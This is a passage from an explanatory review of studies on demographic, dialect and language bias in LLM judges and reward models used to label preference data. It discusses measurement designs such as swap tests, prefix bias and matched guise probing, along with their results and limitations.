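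Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models are particularly vulnerable to these cues. Much of that result comes from three related models with "RM-RB2" in their names, which had rates of 32.5–35.2% for gender and 39.3–55.0% for race. The other four reward models had rates between 15% and 24% on both tests, close to those of the prompted models.

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so any change comes from the added sentence. Prompted models, however, change 7–14% of their verdicts on CALM's preference pairs when given the same prompt again. This instability could account for most of a rate such as DeepSeek-R1's 8.9% for gender, or Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 10.3%. The rates for o4-mini are harder to explain this way. Invented references and changes of position rarely made it choose the wrong label, but the gender statement overturned 18.9% of its correct labels and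 the race statement 25.5%.

Even a large rate is not by itself evidence of discrimination. The responses come from AI systems, so "I am a woman" at the start of one is false and irrelevant, and a careful human annotator might mark it down too. The test has no placebo cue, such as "I am a teacher", to show how much any sentence of this kind counts against a response. It also gives only one rate for gender and one for race, so it doesn't show whether one group fares worse than another.

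People also didn't check that the better response was still better with the statement attached. The two human annotators who validated the benchmark looked only at pairs with rewritten responses, so they saw none of the identity tests. Zhou and colleagues relied on their Gemini 2.5 Pro filter alone for those tests. It removed 173 of the original 500 gender pairs and 203 of the 500 race pairs. Some of these may have been removed because the statement itself changed Gemini's verdict.

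### Author labels on both responses

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave each response in a pair an invented description of its author, then swapped the descriptions without changing the responses. They tested six prompted models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. The material was 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of everyday explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test set for creative writing. The descriptions appeared in the prompt below the two responses, in sentences like "Response 1 was written by a human author".

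The main measure is the verdict shift rate. An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (2025), had used it for labels about a response's age and source. For two labels a and b, it is

VSR = P(first response chosen | labels a, b) − P(first response chosen | labels b, a)

Suppose a judge chooses the first story in 60 of 100 pairs when its author is described as "educated" and the other author as "uneducated", but in only 25 pairs when the descriptions are swapped. The verdict shift rate is 35 percentage points in favour of "educated". A general preference for the first story doesn't affect the result, because the stories stay in the same order.

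The rate is a net figure. If ten of 100 verdicts follow the label "male" and ten others follow "female", the rate is zero, although 20 verdicts changed. Marioriyad and colleagues also describe the rate as the share of verdicts that flip, which would be 20% here, but the figures they report are differences and can be negative.

For gender, the shifts ranged from about 6 points towards "female" to 4 points towards "male", and no model clearly favoured the same gender on both datasets. For ethnicity, they ranged from 3 points towards "White" to 8 points towards "Black". The 8-point shift came from Llama 3 70B on the stories, where Qwen3-235B, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also shifted towards "Black" by 3 to 5 points. All four judged the same 100 pairs, so their agreement adds little evidence.

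Status labels had far larger effects. On the stories, "educated" gained 74 points over "uneducated" with Qwen3-235B as the judge, so at least 74 of its 100 verdicts depended on the label. The gain was 65 points with Claude 3 Haiku, 46 with Llama 3 70B and only 8 with GPT-4o. The judges also favoured the older author, with a shift on the stories of 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29 for Claude 3 Haiku.

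*Justice in Judgment* (2025) found a similar pattern in peer reviews that language models wrote for scientific papers. Prestigious institutions, senior authors and long publication records raised the ratings, sometimes enough to move a rejected paper above the threshold for acceptance. Gender had a less consistent effect. The models rated single papers, so the results support the pattern but don't show how large it is in preference labels.

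### Why both results can be true

A small calculation shows how the designs differ. Let q₁ and q₂ be the quality scores of two responses. Let c be the change in a response's score from carrying any identity statement at all, and g_a and g_b the further changes from naming group a or group b. In JudgeBiasBench only the better response carries a statement, so its lead over the other changes by

c + g_a

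When both responses carry a label, the first response's lead is q₁ − q₂ + g_a − g_b, because c appears on both sides and cancels. After the swap it is q₁ − q₂ + g_b − g_a. The swap therefore changes the lead by

2(g_a − g_b)

A judge that penalizes every irrelevant personal statement, and does so equally for all groups, would have a large negative c and equal values of g. It would do badly on JudgeBiasBench but show no shift in the swap test, which fits both sets of results.

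The swap test compares one named group with another, so it can't measure any penalty for naming a group at all. If a judge penalised "Black" and "White" equally compared with no label, the penalty would also cancel out. That judge would still put people at a disadvantage if they mention their race more often than others do.

Random changes raise a bias sensitivity rate but tend to cancel out in a verdict shift rate.

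Another possible explanation is that models have learned to be cautious about race and gender, because developers train them not to discriminate by either. An explicit label may trigger that training in a way that "uneducated" does not. This could explain why gender moved verdicts less than education did in the swap test, but it does not explain the gap between the two studies, because "I am black" is just as explicit as an author label.

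Special training to be cautious about race and gender could explain the swap test results, but so could a judge that treats labels as evidence. An author's education is some evidence about the quality of an explanation, and a judge that is unsure which answer is correct might use it, while gender tells it almost nothing. The judge should still ignore the label, since it has the full text. But a judge that used labels this way could show a large shift for education and a small one for gender without any special training. *Justice in Judgment* offers some support for caution, because final ratings sometimes looked neutral while finer "soft scores" still revealed a preference. Marioriyad and colleagues collected only verdicts with brief reasons, which cannot separate the two explanations.

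Sample size explains little of the gap, because even with 100 pairs per dataset, the swap test would have detected a preference for one group strong enough to overturn a quarter of the labels. It could have missed a true shift of a few points, so it does not prove that these judges are neutral. The choice of judges might matter more, since the two studies had no models in common and the swap test included no reward models.

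### Reward models that prefer one group to another

Tests on reward models show that a statement of gender or race can affect scores whichever group it names, and that the model can favour one group at the same time. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on human preferences and then added statements such as "I am a woman", "I am a man", "I am black" or "I am white" to the start of the responses. They call a systematic reaction to such an opening "prefix bias". They built the reward models on seven open language models, the newest of which was Llama 2, from 2023.

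The winrate deviation compares two copies of the same response that differ only in their prefix. It is w − 0.5, where w is the share of cases in which the copy with prefix p₁ beats the copy with prefix p₂, and it should be zero. In one example, a Llama 2 7B reward model was trained on data from a Reddit legal advice forum, where readers' votes determined which answer counted as better. The copy with "I am a woman" beat the copy without a prefix 98.8% of the time and beat the copy with "I am a man" 90.5% of the time. The copy with "I am black" beat the copy with "I am white" 79.4% of the time.

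The two copies are otherwise identical, so even a tiny bias decides every comparison and makes these win rates look more dramatic than they are. How much the bias matters in practice depends on whether it can outweigh a real difference between two answers. Kumar and colleagues tested this by adding prefixes to ordinary pairs and measuring accuracy. The table shows the change in percentage points from the accuracy without any prefix, 79.05%.

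| Prefix on the better answer | Worse answer: no prefix | Worse answer: "I am a man" | Worse answer: "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3.7 | −18.0 |
| "I am a man" | +1.6 | −0.4 | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman" | +9.0 | +5.8 | −0.1 |

When both answers carried the same prefix, accuracy hardly changed. It rose by 5.8 points when the better answer was marked "woman" and the other "man", and fell by 9.2 points when the two were swapped. Both answers carry a statement in these comparisons, so the effect of having one cancels out, and the difference reflects a preference for "woman". Accuracy was lower still on a forum about human resources, where a Llama 2 7B reward model was right only 47.08% of the time, below chance, when the better answer was marked "man" and the other "woman".

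The direction of the effect depended on the training data. Reward models trained on data from the four Reddit forums preferred "woman" to both "man" and no prefix. For race, they usually ranked "black" first, then "hispanic", then "white", and no prefix last, although this pattern was less consistent. Reward models trained on an Anthropic dataset of responses generated by a language model preferred no prefix to either gender. For race, they ranked no prefix and "white" about equally, and "black" last.

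Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human-sounding statement is unnatural in a machine-written response. On Reddit, by contrast, the person giving advice may well be a woman and may have a reason to mention it. The responses in JudgeBiasBench are also machine-written, and the statement also lowers a response's chances there, so a general penalty for the sentence is a plausible cause of the high rates. This does not rule out racial bias in those reward models, because the models trained on Anthropic's data still preferred "white" to "black" when both responses had an unnatural opening.

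These results all come from reward models trained on people's choices. They show that a model can learn to react to identity from preference data, but not whether an LLM annotator would put the same pattern into the labels. The reward models are also several generations old.

### Newer judges and other groups

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) repeated CALM's tests on much newer judges and added the placebo that CALM lacked. The study placed a note such as "Assistant A identifies as Black" after the two responses in each of 439 preference pairs. The note named one of six groups: women, Black people, homosexual people, Muslims, refugees and people who are HIV positive. Each response received each note in turn, which makes 5,268 prompts per judge. The placebo note gave the assistant's identity as "software engineer".

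The excess is the share of verdicts that change after the note minus the share that change when the judge receives the original prompt a second time. Identity notes changed no more verdicts than a repeat did for GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B, and the excess was 2 in 100 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The control note, about a software engineer, gave almost the same figures for these five models, between −1 and 2. The excess was slightly larger for two older models, but no larger for identity notes than for the control. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 4 with both, and for GPT-4o it was 3 with identity notes and 4 with the control.

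GPT-3.5 Turbo was also tested in JudgeBiasBench, where a statement inside the better response overturned 16.3% of its correct labels for gender and 21.7% for race. When the cue was a note outside the responses, about 8% of its verdicts changed, and roughly half of those would have changed on a repeat run anyway. The comparison is loose because the pairs and prompts also differed, but it suggests that the position of the cue matters a great deal even for the same judge. A false first-person statement becomes part of the response and can make it worse, whereas a note from the evaluator doesn't affect the response's quality.

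The same study covers eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Seven showed no clear bias in the identity test. The exception was Kev 4B, a small open model, which had an excess of 9 for identity notes against 5 for the control. On average, an identity note lowered the probability of the response it named by 1 to 5 percentage points, a drop that verdicts alone would not show. The software engineer note lowered it by 1 to 4 points, so most of the effect seems to come from having a note at all.

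The figures for the LLM judges pool six groups, so the average could hide a reaction to one group. The typed decision models showed no difference between the groups. CALM also instructs judges to be as objective as possible and not to favour certain names of the assistants, which may suppress a reaction that a plainer labelling prompt would allow. The swap test's only instruction was to choose the better response, "considering correctness and clarity".

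Lukassen and colleagues did not test labels for education or age, which had affected the older judges most. The closest test attributed the worse response to a famous recent model and the better one to an old, weak model. This changed 1 or 2 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for four of the five judges from 2026, and 6 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The comparable figures for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 6 and 10. Newer judges may be less influenced by status in general, but a test of a model's reputation is weak evidence of how they would treat a person's education.

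### Why written reasons are a weak audit

Marioriyad and colleagues tested whether a developer could find bias by reading an LLM annotator's rationales. They asked for a brief explanation with each verdict and counted how often it referred to the label. The table shows some of the widest gaps between the label's effect on a judge's verdicts and how often the judge's explanations mentioned it.

| Judge and material | Labels | Verdict shift | Explanations that mention the label |
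|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Educated or uneducated | 65 points | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B, stories | Human or language model | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ELI5 | Black or White | 0 points | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B, ELI5 | Black or White | −3 points | 46% |

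Claude 3 Haiku almost never mentioned education in its explanations, although the education label decided most of its verdicts. Searching Qwen3-235B's explanations for ethnicity would have suggested that ethnicity influenced its verdicts, but they barely changed with the ethnicity label. No judge ever mentioned gender, and none mentioned age when judging stories.

A judge can mention a label to reject it. When Lukassen and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5.5 that 90% of people preferred the worse of two responses, the model mentioned the claim in its explanation, dismissed it as no measure of accuracy and chose the better response. A simple count of mentions would not distinguish this explanation from one that relied on the claim. Such claims still changed 6 of 100 of the model's verdicts beyond chance, so one sensible explanation does not guarantee that its other verdicts were unaffected.

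The explanations also mentioned the labels least often where the labels had the most influence. Averaged over all judges and kinds of label, the shift was about 23 points on the stories and 18 on ELI5, but the explanations mentioned the label in 2% of cases on the stories and 10% on ELI5. On a factual question, a judge has definite points to discuss, and the author's education can be one of them. On a story, the judge usually discusses the writing, and can use it to support almost any verdict.

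The judge may leave gender or race labels out of its rationale partly because it is asked for a brief reason, which has room for only one or two considerations. Longer reasoning might mention the labels more often. When rationales are short, as they usually are in preference datasets, an auditor learns more from swapping the labels and running the judge again than from reading the rationales.

### Cues closer to real preference data

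All of these tests state an identity explicitly in a single sentence. Lukassen and colleagues point out that identity usually shows in other ways, such as names, topics or dialect, and warn against using their results to certify a judge as fair. A judge that has learned to ignore "identifies as Black" may still react to a name that is common among Black Americans. Their study and those by Zhou and colleagues, Marioriyad and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues did not use names or cover disability. Religion and sexual orientation appear only in the notes about Muslims and homosexual people.

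The tests also attach the identity to the author of a response. In preference data for an AI assistant, a machine writes the responses, so an identity cue is more likely to come from the user. The cue is then in the prompt, which both responses share, and a biased annotator would prefer different kinds of answers for different users. For instance, it might prefer warm advice for women and direct advice for men.

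In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write persuasive messages to recipients who differed only in gender. The messages to women were more affectionate, polite and focused on the relationship, while those to men were more direct and practical. If such messages were used as candidate responses, an annotator that shared the stereotype could reinforce it by preferring the messages that fit it, even if none of them mentioned the recipient's gender.

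The study had GPT-4o compare the messages on 19 features of persuasive language, such as formality and appeals to emotion, but did not ask any model which message was better. To see whether words like "man" and "woman" had influenced these ratings, Pauli and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones in the texts of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and had GPT-4o rate the texts again. The ranking of the 19 differences between messages to women and to men hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for political arguments.

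GPT-4o was therefore responding mainly to the style of the texts, and human readers noticed the same broad differences. A rank correlation would not show whether all 19 differences had grown or shrunk by the same proportion. The result also concerns descriptions of style, not preferences. A model could describe a text the same way with or without the word "woman" and still prefer a different text for a woman.

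## Do the labels penalise dialects and other non-standard language?

Reward models often score a response lower when it is in African American English (AAE), and language models tend to rate people who write in non-standard ways less favourably. Few studies have tested whether LLM annotators also disfavour such language when choosing between two responses, and the texts in several well-known tests differ in more than dialect.

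A dialect has its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, and some of the pronunciation shows in spelling. Dialect features appear throughout a text, but writers rarely name the dialect. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) point out that a conversation with a chatbot always uses some dialect, even if the user never states their identity.

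Counterfactual tests are harder to run for dialect than for a stated identity. An auditor can delete "I am black" from a response and leave the rest unchanged, but changing the dialect means rewriting the text, which can also change its tone, length or clarity. An annotator prompted to reward clear, well-written answers may also treat standard grammar as part of writing well, even if the prompt doesn't mention dialect.

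### How reward models treat African American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 open reward models on pairs of texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, which most other studies call AAE and Standard American English.

The researchers started from RewardBench, a test set that gives a better and a worse response to each prompt. After removing programming tasks, they had 1,843 items, almost all in standard English. They converted the prompts and responses into AAE with two sets of ten rules. The first set changes grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and the second changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. In earlier work, AAE speakers had found each grammar rule accurate at least 91.4% of the time. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for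 naturalness.

The first test measured how often each model gave the better response the higher score. Accuracy fell for all 17 models when the text was in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The average drop was 4 points, or about 70 more wrong choices in 1,843. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one item, a user asks for help interpreting blood test results. In standard English, InternLM2-20B, the most accurate of the 17, gave the higher score to a response that recommended seeing a doctor. In AAE, it gave the higher score to one that offered to interpret the results itself.

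The other tests compared scores for the same text in the two varieties. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the average difference measured in standard deviations. A positive value means the scores favoured standard English. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Texts compared | Models favouring each variety | Range of d |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in standard English and their converted AAE versions | Standard 17, AAE 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
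| Human-written AAE texts and their standard translations | Standard 6, AAE 9, neither 2 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Standard and AAE replies to an AAE prompt | Standard 17, AAE 0 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Standard and AAE replies to a standard prompt | Standard 17, AAE 0 | 0.39 to 0.96 |

All 17 models scored replies in standard English higher than replies in African American English (AAE), even when the prompt was in AAE. For 13 of them, this preference was slightly weaker than with a standard prompt, so the user's dialect made little difference.

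On the human-written texts, however, more models favoured AAE than standard English. Mire and colleagues attribute this partly to the texts, which are mostly tweets, so the models had to score each one as a reply even though there was no prompt. The models may also favour original texts over conversions. In the RewardBench test, the standard English texts are the originals, and the AAE versions come from rules that produce rather unnatural text. In the human-written set, the AAE texts are the originals and the standard English versions are translations. A model that marked down any awkward writing could therefore favour standard English in the first test and AAE in the second.

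The loss of accuracy is harder to explain by a general penalty on converted text. Both responses in a pair had gone through the same conversion, so such a penalty would lower both scores and leave their order unchanged. The models were evidently worse at telling good responses from bad ones in AAE, although some of the loss may come from conversions that obscured the meaning.

### Matched guise probing

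The best-known work on dialect and language models tests opinions about speakers instead of preferences between responses. Sociolinguists have long used the "matched guise" technique, in which people listen to recordings in different dialects or languages and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this technique to 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

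The researchers inserted a text t into a prompt v, such as "a person who says t tends to be", and measured the probability of adjectives x as the next word. For a pair of texts with the same meaning, the association of an adjective with AAE is

log [P(x | v(t in AAE)) / P(x | v(t in standard English))]

averaged over all pairs. One pair differs in phrases such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". A positive average for "lazy" means that the model links the word more closely to AAE, although no prompt mentions race.

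The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most closely to AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, its top five were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. Training on human feedback made GPT-3.5 describe African Americans more favourably than its predecessor did, but had no clear effect on its associations with the dialect. A judge whose labels change little when a speaker's race is stated may therefore still label AAE differently.

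In the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) ran controls to check whether the models might respond the same way to any unusual text. They tested eight features of AAE separately with short phrases such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking", and all eight evoked the stereotypes to some degree. Appalachian English evoked them about half as strongly as AAE, and Indian English did not evoke them significantly. Standard English with random errors also had about half the effect of AAE, although it was much harder for the models to predict. These controls covered only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are far older and smaller than any current annotator.

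### Paired tweets that differ in more than dialect

Half of Hofmann and colleagues' main evidence comes from 2,019 AAE tweets that crowdworkers rewrote in standard English. Harvey and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use these pairs for matched guise probing, because the two versions also differ in formality and swearing.

Some of these differences came from the instructions, which told the crowdworkers to write out acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons. The crowdworkers also made changes that nobody had requested, such as expanding contractions. They were told to keep most swear words, but in over 10% of cases the AAE version contained more swearing than its translation. In one pair, a string of insults about men's tolerance of pain became a mild remark followed by "What do you think?" A model could rate the writer of the insults as ruder without being prejudiced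 against AAE.

The criticism weakens some findings more than others. Hofmann and colleagues also tested unpaired tweets by different people and got similar results, so the overall result does not depend on the disputed pairs, although unpaired tweets may also differ in topic. The models classed 65.2% of AAE speakers and 60.5% of standard English speakers as having a low IQ with the paired tweets, and 70.7% and 59.9% with the unpaired tweets. The tests of single features and of other dialects did not use the pairs, but the test with random errors did.

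The pairs make up 2,019 of the 2,365 human-written texts in *Rejected Dialects*, so they largely determine the second row of the table. Swearing could count against the AAE versions, and stilted wording could count against the translations, so that row is weak evidence in either direction. The accuracy and reply tests used only the converted RewardBench texts.

Harvey and colleagues recommend collecting new texts from speakers of each dialect or, where that is too expensive, using conversion rules that linguists and speakers have checked. They advise against having a language model write the dialect version, because language models exaggerate dialect features. In their audit of Amazon's shopping chatbot, they varied formality separately from dialect by removing capitals and punctuation and adding typing errors. An auditor can then check whether dialect still has an effect when both versions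 are equally informal.

### Tests of LLM annotators on dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a test similar to preference labelling. The researchers took 17,479 tweets in African American English, had Gemini 3 Flash translate them into standard English, and split each version into a beginning and a continuation. They then showed six open models (14 to 70 billion parameters) a beginning and both continuations in random order, and asked which one continued the text better.

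On the 2,000 test pairs, when the beginning was in standard English, the models chose the standard English continuation 76–89% of the time. When the beginning was in AAE, they chose the AAE continuation only 30–44% of the time, although it was the rest of the same tweet. A separate measure, based on the probability of each continuation, showed the strongest preference for standard English in tweets with constructions such as "ain't nobody".

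The exact size of the preference is uncertain. In the paper's main audit, Gemma 3 27B chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time after an AAE beginning, but only 42.9% of the time on the test pairs. With 2,000 pairs, that gap is too large to be chance, so some other difference between the two runs must have affected the result. Also, a language model wrote the standard continuations and people wrote the AAE ones, so a preference for machine-written text could account for part of the result.

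Most LLM annotators see both responses at once, which may strengthen their reaction to dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets on 12 traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness, showing them the AAE and standard versions either separately or together. The models rated the AAE versions less favourably either way, but the gap was generally larger when they saw the two together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%.

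All the texts in that study come from the 2,019 disputed pairs. Seeing a rude tweet next to a polite translation could also make the difference in politeness more obvious, so the result does not show that the models reacted to dialect alone. But it suggests that scoring one response at a time in an audit could underestimate the annotator's bias when it chooses between responses side by side.

### Second-language writing

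In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) compared emails by learners of Japanese with versions that native speakers had rewritten without changing the content. Six LLMs rated the writers of 145 pairs of emails on a scale from 1 to 5, and 1,536 native speakers each rated the writer of one email. The raters received no information about the writers.

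People rated the learners 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on status (whether the writer seemed intelligent, competent and educated) and 0.49 lower on solidarity (whether the writer seemed approachable, trustworthy and considerate). All six models also rated the learners lower on all three. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.95 points lower on fluency and 0.62 lower on status, a slightly larger status gap than people's. The two smallest models had the smallest gaps.

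Learners do write less fluently, so a lower rating for fluency is accurate, but a lower rating for intelligence is not, because the emails had the same content and small errors in a second language reveal little about intelligence. A preference label would not show which of these judgements decided it, and the models' written comments would help little, as at most 11% of them mentioned the writer's competence.

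The study provides only indirect evidence about preference labels, because the models rated people instead of choosing between responses. Its main strength is that both versions of each email had the same content. Without that control, a gap between groups can't establish bias. For example, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that scores in a widely used collection of English test essays vary by the writers' first language partly because the groups of test-takers differ in proficiency.

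### National varieties and other languages

There is less evidence on national varieties of English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 American forms with their British equivalents and found that American English dominates both training data and generated text. Asking for British English reduced American forms but did not always remove them. The study did not test preference labels. If candidate responses are mostly in American English, an annotator will rarely have to choose between the two varieties.

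Researchers have tested the labels directly for languages other than English. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) reports a test in which four LLM judges compared 419 pairs of responses in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts differed from the English ones. Some of these changes may have occurred only because LLM judges can give different verdicts when a comparison is repeated, but all four judges were also most accurate in English. With ties counted as half correct, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%. GPT-4.1 Mini also produced the translations, so translation errors may explain part of the drop.

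The judges were less accurate in Chinese, but they did not favour English answers. When Yin paired a good English answer with its Chinese translation, the judges called a tie in 82–98% of cases and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, preferred the Chinese version in 15.0% of cases and the English version in 2.6%.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found a preference for English with a different design. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, had to pick the correct answer to exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. The researchers measured the preference as

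accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language

A judge that ignored language would score about zero. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. When it was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always favoured the language of the question.

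Yin's judges could call a tie when two answers had the same content. Zhou, Luo and colleagues' judges had to pick the correct answer, and when they could not identify it, the language of the answers could affect their choice. A preference for an English answer to an English question can also be reasonable, because users usually want a reply in their own language. A preference for English answers to questions in other languages is a clearer sign of bias.

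Judges can also apply different scales to different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four prompted LLMs and four reward models score the same content in 23 languages. The prompted models' average scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew receiving some of the highest scores and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. The reward models' scores tended to be higher for languages with less web text, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Several earlier studies that Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite found lower scores for languages with less text, so the direction seems to depend on the judges and the material.

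Such a shift cancels out when both responses in a pair are in the same language, so pairwise accuracy does not reveal it. On safety questions, one reward model was 93% accurate in English and 87% in Ukrainian, yet the same score cut-off accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Some developers, such as the LLM-jp project, discard preference pairs whose best response scores too low. In a multilingual dataset, this rule could keep more pairs in the languages to which the annotator gives higher scores, even if every label were correct.

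### When is a preference for standard English fair?

It matters whose voice the response is in, as well as whether the user asked for formal writing. When a model edits or continues a user's writing, changing AAE into standard English makes a change the user did not ask for. The choices in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* are of this kind, so they are hard to defend as a fair reading of the task. The paper also cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

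Mire and colleagues found that reward models favour standard English replies to AAE prompts. This looks like bias if a good assistant should match the user's dialect, but many users may not want that when the assistant is speaking in its own voice. They cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. An annotator that always rewarded replies in the user's dialect could therefore also serve these users badly. It would be better to judge replies by AAE speakers' preferences than by a general rule favouring either variety.

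Clarity is a weaker reason to penalise non-standard language than it seems. A sentence in AAE is clear to a user who writes that way, so an annotator that marks it down as unclear is judging it for a different reader. The penalty is more justified when a response is for a general audience, or when a learner's error makes a sentence ambiguous. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by stating in the labelling prompt who the reader is and whether grammar and register count.

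Like other identity cues, non-standard language usually enters preference data through the user's prompt, while the responses are mostly in standard English. An annotator can therefore seldom reject a response for its dialect, but it may misinterpret the prompt and choose the worse of two standard English responses, which is unfair however the task is interpreted. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test comes closest to measuring this problem, but they converted both the prompt and the responses into dialect, so the test can't show how much of the loss in accuracy came from the prompt.

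## Whose opinions do the labels match?

Labels from language models are closer to some groups' opinions than to others', though they don't fully match any one group's. When LLMs rated how offensive or polite a text was, their ratings were slightly closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black annotators, at least on the dataset that most of the studies share. Three reward models scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. Both findings are only indirect evidence about preference labels, because no LLM annotator in these studies chose the better of two responses that expressed different opinions.

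Researchers compare a model's preferences with survey answers or ratings from people whose backgrounds they know. Counterfactual tests are of little use here because changing the opinion in a response changes its content.

### How to compare a model with a group

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes a method for reward models. The reward model scores every answer option c to a survey question q, and a softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

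P(c | q) = exp(r(q, c)) / [sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all options c′]

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next step is to measure the distance d between the model's shares, D_M, and the shares of a group's members who chose each answer, D_G. Alignment is the average over all questions of

1 − d(D_M(q), D_G(q)) / d_max

where d_max is the largest possible distance. An alignment of 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

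For options with a natural order, Yang uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and by how many steps, to produce the other. With N options, the largest distance is N − 1. For options without an order, Yang uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which treats all options as equally far apart.

Suppose a question asks whether a country should admit more immigrants, the same number or fewer, and a reward model gives these answers scores of 2, 1 and 0.

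| | More | Same | Fewer | Alignment with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 67% | 24% | 9% | – |
| Group A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.86 |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.56 |

Turning the model's distribution into group A's requires moving 6 percentage points one step, from "more" to "same", and 11 points two steps, from "more" to "fewer". The distance is 0.06 + 2 × 0.11 = 0.28. Dividing by the maximum distance of 2 gives 0.14, so the alignment is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86.

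A model can have a high alignment with a group without sharing its opinions. A reward model that gave all three answers the same score would have an alignment of 0.85 with both groups, despite having no preference among the answers. Alignment also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the original scores to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the model's order of preference unchanged but lowers its alignment with group A to 0.72. Comparing groups under the same model is therefore more informative than comparing models.

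### Seven reward models and 60 groups

Yang applied this method to seven open reward models in 2024, using human opinions from OpinionQA and PRISM. OpinionQA contains 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and the answers of 60 groups of Americans. PRISM is a collection of conversations in which people of known backgrounds gave feedback on language models.

Overall alignment with PRISM's participants ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia 7B, and depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. Some of that range may reflect how widely each model's scores are spread rather than which responses it scores higher.

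The order of the groups was more consistent across reward models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, so groups that aligned well with one model tended to align well with the others. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with strongly ideological views ranked low.

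This consistency varied by attribute. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship. On PRISM, the correlations for individual attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

The groups may fall in the same order for reasons other than shared opinions. When a group's members disagree, their answers are spread across the options, and so are those of a reward model with weak preferences, so the two will look aligned whatever the group believes. Strongly ideological people probably give more uniform answers, which would put them further from any such model. The order of the groups also doesn't determine what a language model learns, because the groups can be in the same order for two reward models that prefer different answers.

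At least two of the seven reward models learned from LLM labels. Starling's developers describe their method as RLAIF, and Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM partly on GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback. The two models' alignment scores on PRISM, 0.893 and 0.887, are well within the range of the other five, whose training labels Yang does not describe. Two models are too few to show whether LLM labels make a difference.

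### Stereotypes in reward models

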